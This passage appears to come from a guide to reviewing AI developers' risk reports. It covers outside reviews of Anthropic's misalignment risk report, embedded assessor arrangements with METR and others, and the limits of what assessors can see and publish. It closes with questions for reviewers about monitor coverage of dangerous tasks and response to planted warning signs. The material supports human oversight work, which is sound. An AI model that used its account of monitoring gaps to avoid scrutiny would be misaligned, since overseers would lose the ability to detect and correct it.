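Outside reviews differ greatly in what the reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether the monitors work as described.

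METR also had extensive private data for the November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redacted material mattered to the findings. Without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether a reviewer found nothing or wasn't allowed to report what it found.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

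These arrangements should make it easier to test the links that depend on facts inside a company, such as monitoring coverage and response times. But the assessors have less authority than a bank supervisor, who can set the limit and order a bank to change its conduct. They can report that a risk is too high, but the developer still decides whether to accept it.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What harms does the argument leave out, and who would bear them?
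2. Which harms could happen on the first attempt, and what would block them before they took effect?
3. What probability does "low" stand for, and did the developer choose the limit before it saw the estimate?
4. Which assumption would weaken the most safeguards if it were false?
5. What share of the dangerous tasks, rather than of all tasks, does a monitor read?
6. When did the developer last plant a serious warning sign, and how long did staff take to act on it?
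7. Which parts of the argument would a more capable model make false?
8. What could outside assessors not see, and what could the developer stop them from publishing?
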